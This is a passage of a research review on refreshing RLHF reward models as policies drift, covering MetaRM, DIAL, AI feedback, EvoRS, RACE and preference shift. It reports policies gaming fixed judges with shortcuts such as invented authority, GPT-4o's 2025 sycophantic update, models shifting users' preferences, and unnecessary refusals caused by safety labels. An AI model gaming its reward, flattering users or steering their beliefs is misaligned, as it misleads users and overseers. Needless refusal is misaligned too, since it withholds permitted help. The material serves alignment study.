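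Readers can't tell from benchmark scores whether a company used fresh human labels, old ones or hardly any. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on newer NVIDIA models, compares two number formats on fifteen measures of agent tasks, coding, reasoning, knowledge and long documents. A model could do well on all fifteen with any of these approaches to labeling.

A report would be much more informative if it stated when people made the labels, which model wrote the responses they judged, whether the reward model changed between rounds, and how often its choices matched people's on the final policy's outputs. NVIDIA's 2024 report gives unusual detail about its data and training but omits this match rate. NVIDIA could have estimated the rate to within about three percentage points by having people label 1,000 new pairs from the final policy, which would have cost around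 $1,300 at Banerjee and colleagues' price.

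## Methods that update the reward model without new human labels

A team that can't afford more human labels can still generate new responses from the current policy for almost nothing, but it won't have human judgements of them. Researchers have proposed several ways to update the reward model without those judgements, or to do without a reward model. Some try to learn more from the old human labels, while others use another model to judge the new responses.

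### Spreading out the scores

As training changes the policy, a frozen reward model may start giving nearly the same score to all the policy's responses. Dou, Liu and colleagues observed this while training a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO (*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, AAAI 2025). Their method, MetaRM, retrains the reward model to separate the new responses while still fitting the original human preference pairs.

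For each prompt, the latest policy writes five responses, which nobody labels. MetaRM measures how far apart their scores are:

J = (2/k²) · Σ σ(|r(y_i) − r(y_j)|)

The sum runs over all pairs of the k responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each training step first shifts the reward model's parameters in the direction that increases J. At the shifted parameters, the algorithm calculates the update that would improve the fit to a batch of the original human-labeled pairs. It then undoes the shift and applies only the update.

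Dou and colleagues use a rough approximation to argue that MetaRM gives more weight to human pairs that also help separate the new responses. Suppose all the policy's answers about the wine stain now have around twenty-five steps, so the number of steps no longer distinguishes them. Some annotators chose based on whether the advice was correct. Their choices still help rank the new answers, so MetaRM should learn more from them.

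But J does not depend on which response is better. In the three-response example, people value A at 1, B at 1.5 and C at 0. A reward model with exactly these scores has gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. If it scored C at 2.5 instead, it would have the same three gaps and therefore the same J, but it would rank the worst response first. Only the human pairs could show which scores are correct, and they contain hardly any C responses.

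Dou and colleagues ran several rounds, updating the reward model each time. After every round, people compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on 100 prompts. The table gives the trained policy's wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–20 | 44–17 | 54–30 |
| 2 | 63–9 | 65–8 | 57–31 |
| 3 | 72–6 | 69–2 | 63–22 |
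| 4 | 68–5 | 65–12 | 77–16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69–19 |

Answers improved for three or four rounds without any new labels. In every task, the last round had four to eight fewer wins in 100 than the round before. That drop could be chance, and the researchers may have stopped each task at its first decline.

People also preferred the best round's answers to those from ordinary PPO, by 58 to 18 on harmlessness, 67 to 5 on helpfulness and 54 to 27 on summaries. Some of this advantage may come from the extra rounds, because the paper doesn't include a policy trained for as many rounds against a frozen reward model. Wu and colleagues' SPPO policies also improved for three rounds with a fixed judge.

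The paper doesn't report how accurately the updated reward model ranked new responses. On held-out pairs from the old data, the model was about as accurate as one trained the ordinary way. Its scores for new responses were more spread out, but the method trains the model to spread them out, so the wider spread isn't evidence that it ranked them correctly.

### Making new responses look like old ones

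DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to tell the embeddings of old and new responses apart. The rest of the network learns to produce embeddings that the critic can't separate, while the reward output keeps learning from the labelled old pairs. If the embeddings of old and new responses end up in the same region, whatever separates good from bad among the old responses should also work for the new ones.

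The paper supports this with a bound on the reward model's error:

error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + (K/2) · W

Here the error is the average probability the reward model gives to the wrong choice. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the old distribution would have to move to match the new one. K limits how quickly the score can change between similar responses. If the old error is 0.20, K is 2 and W is 0.1, the new error is at most 0.30.

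The proof assumes that the reward model's scores change smoothly, but it also needs to assume that people's preferences do. If people reverse their preference between two very similar kinds of answer, W can be tiny while the reward model gets every new pair wrong. The paper acknowledges a related danger, that the network may learn a shortcut that lines up the embeddings without carrying over the right idea of quality. Matching the two sets also works best when they contain a similar mix of good and bad answers, but successful training should change that mix.

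Two of the paper's tests compare DIAL with new labels, though neither involves a changing policy. In one, the researchers trained reward models on English answers from Reddit and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Using unlabelled translations raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%, as much as using labelled ones. In the other, the reward model learned from short fragments of student arguments and then scored whole essays. Unlabelled essays raised its correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.58, only about 18% of the gain from labelled essays, which raised it to 0.86.

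Translating answers hardly changes which one is better, but a whole essay has qualities that a fragment can't have. When a policy's answers become much longer, the change is probably more like going from a fragment to an essay than like translation.

The only test on a changing policy used 227 prompts to check whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes of PPO, a 2-billion-parameter policy generated new responses and DIAL adapted the reward model to them. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than one trained with a frozen reward model, though the paper shows these results only as a graph. An 8-billion-parameter model classified each response as a refusal or not, and the dataset specified whether it should have been one. The test is therefore objective, but easier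 than judging which of two pieces of advice people would prefer.

### Asking a general model for scores

The direct method in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) trains no reward model, so there is none to become outdated. Instead, a general language model rates each response from 1 to 10 during policy training. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For example, if the model assigns probabilities of 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. The method then rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

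Human annotators preferred the resulting policy to its supervised starting point 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. Policies trained with a reward model fitted to human labels won 73% and 64% of the time against the same starting points. The scoring model was no larger than the policy. Annotators also preferred the direct method's summaries, 60% to 40%, to those from a policy trained with a reward model fitted to labels from a general model the same size as the scoring model.

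This reward uses no human preference labels. Human judgement affects it only indirectly, through the scoring instructions that people wrote and whatever the general model learned about good answers from its own training. The annotators who compared the finished policies did not influence the scores during training.

Lee and colleagues present the method as a solution to "stale" reward models. It removes one cause of the problem, because the scoring model was not fitted to the starting policy's responses. But the scoring model is fixed, so a policy can learn to exploit its errors, as happened with the fixed judge in *Rubric Dropout*. Each policy in the comparison also trained for only a single run, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen over many rounds.

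Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that AI feedback replaces a simplified version of human values with another model's approximation of them, including that model's blind spots. In Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the scoring model was the checkpoint the policy started from. If that checkpoint couldn't recognise a kind of mistake, training couldn't correct it.

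### Changing how the scores are calculated

Two methods from autumn 2026 change the scoring during training. Both start from a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge model uses to score responses.

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that changing the criteria isn't enough, because how a judge applies them also matters. They scored 20 pieces of writing that contained invented experts or statistics. The pieces averaged 0.96 out of 1 on a checklist and 0.71 on an overall quality rating, but only 0.42 under a method that deducts points for specific flaws.

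EvoRS can change the criteria, the method of scoring and the formula that combines the scores. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent responses and their scores, looks for a weakness in the scoring, and proposes several changes. EvoRS tests each proposal on the same responses and adopts the best one, or keeps the current scoring if none is an improvement. In one training run on writing tasks, responses with leftover placeholders and word counts were getting high scores. EvoRS began multiplying the main score by a penalty factor, so a response with a quality score of 0.9 and a penalty factor of 0.5 would get 0.45.

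Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each of several scoring systems, using a 27-billion-parameter judge. The quality scores below are out of 100 and are averaged across three other models' ratings. The last column shows how often an AI auditor found known shortcuts in the writing, such as invented authority.

| Scoring during training | Writing | Role-play | Shortcuts in writing |
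|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% |
| Fixed criteria for the whole task | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% |
| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 59.6 | 11.0% |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 | 6.0% |
| EvoRS's final system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | 5.4% |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% |

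In writing, full EvoRS won 502 comparisons against fixed criteria for each prompt and lost 463, a small advantage that could be chance. In role-play, it won 145 and lost 49. A count of repeated phrases, which needs no judge, supports the role-play result. About 12% of five-word sequences were repeats with EvoRS, compared with 31% under the fixed criteria and 23% before training.

Using EvoRS's final scoring system from the start did well on shortcuts but hardly changed role-play quality. Scoring that suits the last version of a policy may therefore not suit earlier ones. Similarly, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that labels from all rounds work better than the latest labels alone.

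Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, use one 8-billion-parameter model both as the policy and to write the rubrics. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge applies the rubrics. Their method, RACE, compares eight responses to each prompt. If the scores differ enough, the policy trains on the responses. If the scores are nearly the same, RACE ignores the group when the responses are also nearly the same. When the responses differ, it attributes the close scores to the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair.

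When too many groups have uniformly high scores, RACE stops training the policy and trains the rubric writer on the saved pairs. For each pair, the model writes eight new rubrics, and the reward for each one is

m_new / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

where m is the score of the response that was ahead under the old rubric minus the score of the other. A new rubric gets the full reward if it keeps that response ahead by at least the old margin, or by 0.05 if the old margin was smaller.

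RACE averaged 73.0 on eight tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Policies trained with static rubrics averaged 70.1 to 71.1, and one whose rubric writer was trained on a fixed schedule averaged 71.3. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but took the other results from earlier reports, so a difference of two points may partly reflect different setups. The tests have known answers and nobody asked people which policy they preferred, so the results show that RACE can improve ability, but not that its policy follows human judgement more closely.

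Accuracy on other models' responses again poorly predicted the result of training. A conventional reward model from the Skywork project scored 86.4% on the RewardBench 2 test of reward models, compared with 49.2% for RACE's rubrics, but it produced the weakest policy, with an average of 63.5.

The rubrics became less able to separate responses even though they were updated. Throughout training, all eight responses received the same score in about a quarter of groups, and that score was nearly always at least 0.8. The average spread of scores within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064.

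### When the scoring and the policy drift together

Wang and colleagues warn that when a policy and its evaluator keep adapting to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. RACE's reward for new rubrics shows how this could happen. Suppose the old rubric gives a confident wrong answer 0.82 and a cautious correct one 0.80. A new rubric earns the maximum reward of 1 if it puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.05, and −1 if it puts the correct answer ahead by 0.05. The policy then trains on the wider gap and gives confident wrong answers more often. If the old rubric's scores tie exactly, an arbitrary rule decides which answer should be ahead.

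The usual internal checks would show an improvement, with fewer ties and more varied scores. But these checks measure whether the evaluator gives responses different scores, not whether it ranks them correctly. MetaRM's J has the same weakness.

Updating the reward model also makes its scores harder to interpret. If the average score rises from 7 to 9 after an update, the answers may be better, or the new criteria may only be easier to satisfy. A frozen reward model would have applied the same standard to both sets of answers.

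MetaRM and DIAL limit this drift by keeping the original human pairs in the loss, so training penalises an evaluator that starts to contradict people's old choices. EvoRS could easily add a similar safeguard, because it already tests every proposed change and could also reject any that reduces the number of old human pairs ranked correctly. These safeguards only protect judgements that the old pairs cover.

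Independent judges can catch errors specific to the evaluator used in training. EvoRS's final evaluation used three judges from different companies, none of which had been used in training, and all three ranked its policy first on both tasks. This is good evidence that the policy hadn't merely learned to score well with one judge, but it doesn't rule out that the policy learned to satisfy preferences that language models share. In a separate check of rankings, three AI judges agreed with one another on 84% of pairs, while human rankings agreed with the AI consensus on 71%. Shared preferences among the models would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is uncertain because the human figure comes from only 20 groups of four responses.

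Small human checks on current outputs can address the problem most directly. If people's agreement with the evaluator fell from 75% to 65%, 200 new pairs would probably reveal it, with a standard error of about three points. Labeling them would cost around $260 at Banerjee and colleagues' price. The pairs must come from the latest policy each time and stay out of training. If the team uses the same 200 pairs to choose between dozens of versions of the evaluator, it will eventually select one that happens to fit those pairs. A team that regularly collects new pairs is already paying for part of a refresh, though it uses the labels to detect errors rather than correct them.

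### Old human judgement or another model's

The methods differ most in where their judgements about new responses come from.

| Method | Original labelled pairs in the loss | New judgement | Who or what judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRM | Yes | None | People and GPT-4 |
| DIAL, changing-policy test | Yes | None | A model, against known correct behaviour |
| Direct AI feedback | No | A general model's ratings | People |
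| EvoRS | No | GPT-5.4's changes and a judge model's scores | Three other models, with small human checks of the audits |
| RACE | No | The policy's own rubrics and a small judge model's scores | Tests with known answers |

MetaRM and DIAL apply existing human data to new outputs. Direct AI feedback, EvoRS and RACE add judgements from models, although in RACE one of those models is the policy itself. *Skywork-Reward-V2* combined the two approaches by using human labels to guide other models' judgements.

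Stretching the old labels to cover new responses works only if those labels already imply how to judge them. They may not show whether a second patch test makes the wine-stain answer better or worse. A general model, which has learned from far more text than the annotators' comparisons, could well lower the answer's score for the extra test, but it could also raise the score for thoroughness. The team would need to ask people which score was right.

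## Whether new labels restore the original preferences or replace them

If a team asks people to judge the model's latest answers, it will learn what today's annotators think of them. The original annotators might have judged the same answers differently. Training on the new labels fits the model to current judgments, so a team that hopes to recover the original preferences may replace them instead.

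### Repair and replacement

Let h_old(y) be the value that the first annotators would give response y, and h_new(y) the value that today's annotators give it. The frozen reward model's score is h_old plus an error, e_old. The refreshed model's score is h_new plus an error, e_new. The refresh therefore changes the score by

(e_new − e_old) + (h_new − h_old)

Teams pay for new labels to correct the reward model's errors. If the new labels also reflect different human values from the old ones, they replace the original preferences, because the reward model now predicts a different judgement. In simulations with a fixed gold model, these values never differ.

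Repeated training amplifies a change in preferences just as it amplifies an error. Suppose today's annotators value confident answers 0.2 points more than the first annotators did. After ten rounds at a penalty strength of 1, with the reference model reset each round, the odds of a confident answer are about 7.4 times what the original preferences would have produced.

### How today's labels come to differ

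Hiring different people may matter little if they work under the same instructions. OpenAI split the annotators for InstructGPT, an early assistant, into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four of them and tested the models on the fifth. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But all five groups came from one team of about 40 contractors, and a new supplier may recruit from a very different population. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while 68% of Anthropic's were white.

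A change in guidelines can make the same person choose differently. When a user asked InstructGPT for something potentially harmful, annotators labelling training data put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation OpenAI told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Even on the day it was trained, a reward model that had learned its training labels perfectly would have ranked responses to some of these requests differently from the evaluators. Meta reports keeping its guidelines largely consistent, but few developers disclose this much. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found nothing in OpenAI's GPT-4 report or follow-up work about how annotators should rank conflicting aims.

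Annotators can also want the same things as before but fail to recognise them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* cites a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even though they had no time limit. As answers improve, the remaining differences get harder to see. Suppose answer A is worth 1 point and answer B is worth 10, but annotators overlook B's merits 60% of the time. They will then prefer A in 60% of comparisons.

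New labels can also miss a preference when the model's outputs have become less varied. If both answers in a pair have twenty-five steps, an annotator who would much rather have five has no way to show it. The preference is unchanged but missing from the new labels, which is one reason to pool them with the old ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that language models' default responses are similar enough to limit what a reward model can learn about human preferences. The project therefore had annotators compare deliberately dissimilar responses.

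### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which recent human data helped move a model away from an earlier standard. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their negative emotions and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

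The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small weight on a new reward can be enough. Suppose the primary reward puts an honest answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and the users' ratings put the flattering one 3 points ahead. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's lead is 1 − 4w, so the flattering answer wins once w exceeds 25%. (These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

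Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update. Yet its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

The episode is an imperfect example of a refresh because OpenAI added ratings from users instead of retraining its main reward model on new comparisons, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no version trained without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is unknown.

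Still, a team that measured human anchoring only by recent user feedback would have counted this update as a success. Within days, people's considered judgement differed from their quick reactions and was closer to the older written standard. A thumbs-up given straight after an answer can't record later regret. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

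### When the policy changes people's tastes

Users' ratings of ChatGPT misled OpenAI, which could have happened even if the users' tastes had stayed the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* studies what happens if people's tastes change because they keep seeing a model's outputs.

In its mathematical model, each output has a list of features, and a preference vector w gives the weight people put on each feature. An output's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. Each round follows Ferbach and colleagues' loop, in which the next model trains on people's picks and some fixed reference data, but people's tastes then move towards what the new model produces:

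w_next = (1 − δ) · w + δ · (average features of the new outputs)

Suppose a policy writes brief and detailed answers equally often, and people slightly prefer brief ones, with weights of 0.55 for brief and 0.45 for detailed. There is no reference data, people choose from many candidates, and δ, the speed at which tastes adapt, is 0.2. The table compares this case with one in which tastes stay fixed.

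| Round | Brief answers, fixed tastes | Brief answers, changing tastes | How often people prefer brief, changing tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 62% | 62% | 54% |
| 10 | 73% | 84% | 60% |
| 15 | 82% | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | 71% |

If people had started with the same slight lean towards detailed answers, those would have taken over instead. The model can therefore end up in several states, one for each kind of output, depending on where it starts. The researchers call this "winner lock-in". They prove convergence only for cases in which one kind of output already dominates and people already favour it, but the example shows that a much smaller lead can be enough.

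The first annotators were almost indifferent between brief and longer answers, but a team that collected new labels at round 20 would find people preferring brief answers 71% of the time. The team could reasonably conclude that the policy had learned what people wanted, when it had actually changed what they preferred. Training on the new labels would therefore strengthen the shift toward brief answers instead of correcting it.

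The paper proposes adding reference data in every round. With enough of it, the process ends in the same state whatever people preferred at first. In the example, if the reference data contain equal numbers of brief and detailed answers, any share of reference data above a third leads both the outputs and people's preferences to an even split. The paper's general proof, however, would require a share of about 99.7% here.

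Reference data preserve a mix of outputs rather than a preference. In the example, people's original preference for brief answers disappears along with the lock-in. The choice of reference data largely determines the result. The paper uses this in a test with ten kinds of image, four of which the researchers wanted to protect. When one third of the training data was reference data weighted towards those four, each of them stayed above 8% of the output. An evenly spread reference set achieved the same when it made up 80% of the training data, but cost about 50% more.

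The main experiments used an image generator, with a formula in place of people's preferences. When the formula initially favoured aeroplanes, their share of the images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when it initially favoured cats, cats came to dominate. When 90% of each training set was real images, all ten kinds of image stayed roughly equally common. However, δ was only 0.01, so about 82% of the starting preference remained after 20 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues had seen a similar rise in aeroplanes with a fixed preference, so these runs hardly test the effect of changing tastes.

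The paper also tests GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on four kinds of news text. No one knows how quickly real annotators' tastes adapt to an assistant. The paper cites evidence that biased AI writing assistants can shift users' opinions, which makes the mechanism plausible, but annotators also read plenty of text that the policy didn't write.

### Two groups, or two models

If the first annotators and today's annotators want different things, a team might hope to satisfy both. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, prove a limit on this for a loop with two groups whose preferences never change. A model's owner selects from its outputs, and the next model trains on the selection. The public then picks which of the new model's outputs to keep for later training. If the owner and the public have different favourites, the process can't achieve all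 of the following:

- keep producing outputs that only the owner likes best, as well as outputs that only the public likes best
- give the owner and the public equal influence
- reach the same result from every starting model

The paper also concludes that when the owner and the public have no favourite in common, the owner decides which outputs survive because the owner selects first. This result seems to depend on the assumption that each new model exactly matches the owner's selection. If both selections carried over in full and there were many candidates, each round would multiply an output's odds by exp(r_owner) · exp(r_public), and the order wouldn't matter. The output with the highest combined reward would win. If several tied, their shares would depend on the starting model. The three-way conflict would therefore remain even without the owner's advantage.

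Instead of running such a loop, developers can fit one reward model to both groups' labels and keep the starting policy as the reference. This preserves some of each group's favourites and treats the groups equally, but the result depends on the starting policy, so this option also gives up one of the three properties. The paper's tests were much simpler than training a modern assistant. One used points on a plane, and the other trained GPT-2 to write sentences of a few words, with the owner and the public preferring different lengths.

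Good labels can also have bad effects when models train on one another's outputs. For example, a text model might write captions that an image model illustrates. People want vivid captions, and training on more of the ones they pick might make the model's captions one point more vivid but one point less accurate. If each point of lost accuracy makes the pictures two points less vivid, and training on those pictures makes the captions lose the same two points, the captions end up one point less vivid overall.

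Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) derive a formula for such effects in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. In their text-and-image example, a direct gain of 1 becomes a loss of 0.5, although with their coefficients repeated retraining would overshoot more each time instead of settling. The simpler example above settles after two rounds.

They also trained two image generators, one for people who like warm colours and one for people who like cool colours. Raising the share of human-style selections in the warm model's training data from 50% to 60% made its images warmer as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In a setting with a larger share from the cool model, the same change made them less warm. (A colour formula made the selections.)

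The language experiment did not show the reversal. Two models with 0.5 billion parameters, one for summaries and one for paraphrases, trained entirely on each other's data, and their scores on their own tasks hardly changed. The reversal is mainly a concern for developers who train on web text, which includes output from other companies' models. Refreshing labels within one company's pipeline creates no such loop between models unless they exchange training data.

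### The case for letting preferences change

The original labels shouldn't take priority over new ones just because they came first. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. A policy that kept matching those labels would keep repeating the mistake. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) add in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that safety labels can go out of date when guidelines or users' behaviour change.

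Researchers tested a way to change the standard for judging responses without relabelling everything. A reward model trained only on helpfulness supplies part of the score, and a language model supplies the rest by checking responses against written rules, such as one against judgemental refusals. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune these checks. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the resulting policy scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained with human safety labels. A policy trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so adding the human safety labels lowered the score, largely by causing unnecessary refusals. With written rules, anyone can also see what was replaced by comparing the old version with the new one.

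Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object more generally to treating preferences as fixed. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot will encourage them, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in". They warn that periodically retraining the reward model may not undo it, since a person the system has already influenced may ask for more of the same.

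Following current preferences is also risky. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and loses 100 points, but it turns him into a believer who gains 100 points each time he sees more. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, so a system that maximises the total, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will convert him. A system that maximises his original preferences won't show him the theories, but if he had started as a believer, it would keep him one.

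Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system and find serious flaws in all of them. One of their own proposals allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition.

By these arguments, the cause of a change in preferences matters more than its date. A team has good reason to follow the new labels if the change came from new medical evidence, a corrected guideline or a broader group of annotators. If the policy created the new taste, the team would at least need further evidence that people are better off. A team can't identify the cause from the labels alone, so it has to test for it.

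### Telling restoration from replacement

Pinterest already runs part of the necessary test in content moderation. Its experts maintain a trusted set of labelled images. When the company changes its rules, they relabel the same images under the new ones and count the labels that change, a difference they call the "policy delta". The company separately checks its AI moderator on newly added images to see whether changes in content have made it less accurate (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*).

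A team could start by having today's annotators re-judge 1,000 of the original pairs without seeing the old labels. Suppose two of the original annotators agreed 73% of the time. If today's annotators match the old labels about as often, their standards have probably not changed much, at least for that kind of response. A fall to 65% would be clear evidence of a change, since the sampling error is only about 1.5 points. If half of today's annotators used the old guidelines, the team could see how much of the change came from the instructions and how much from the people.

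The team would also need both groups to judge new outputs. It could rehire some of the original annotators, give them their old guidelines, and have both groups judge 1,000 pairs of responses from the current policy. The table gives hypothetical counts of how often each reward model chooses the response that the original annotators prefer.

| New pairs | Number | Frozen reward model | Refreshed reward model |
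|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups prefer the same response | 800 | 480 | 640 |
| The groups prefer different responses | 200 | 120 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 690 |

In this example, the refresh restores some of the original preferences and replaces others. It corrects many errors on pairs where the original annotators and today's annotators agree, but it produces today's annotators' choice on 150 of the 200 pairs where they differ. Overall agreement with the original annotators still rises from 60% to 69%, so a team would need to check both the total and the disputed pairs to see both effects.

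Some pairs should compare an old response with a new one, so that people can express preferences they can no longer express by comparing only the current policy's outputs. Experts with plenty of time should check a sample for errors that both groups overlook. Each group also needs several judges per pair, or ordinary disagreement between individuals will look like a difference between the groups. With three judges from each group on 1,000 old pairs and 1,000 new ones, the test needs 12,000 judgements, or about $15,600 at Banerjee and colleagues' price.

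The rehired annotators' preferences may have changed too, particularly if they have used chatbots in the meantime. Having them re-judge the old pairs helps to detect this. If they contradict their group's old labels as often as today's annotators do, their opinions of the new outputs can't substitute for the original preferences. The team would then have to rely on the old labels and the written guidelines, which may not cover a twenty-five-step answer about a wine stain.
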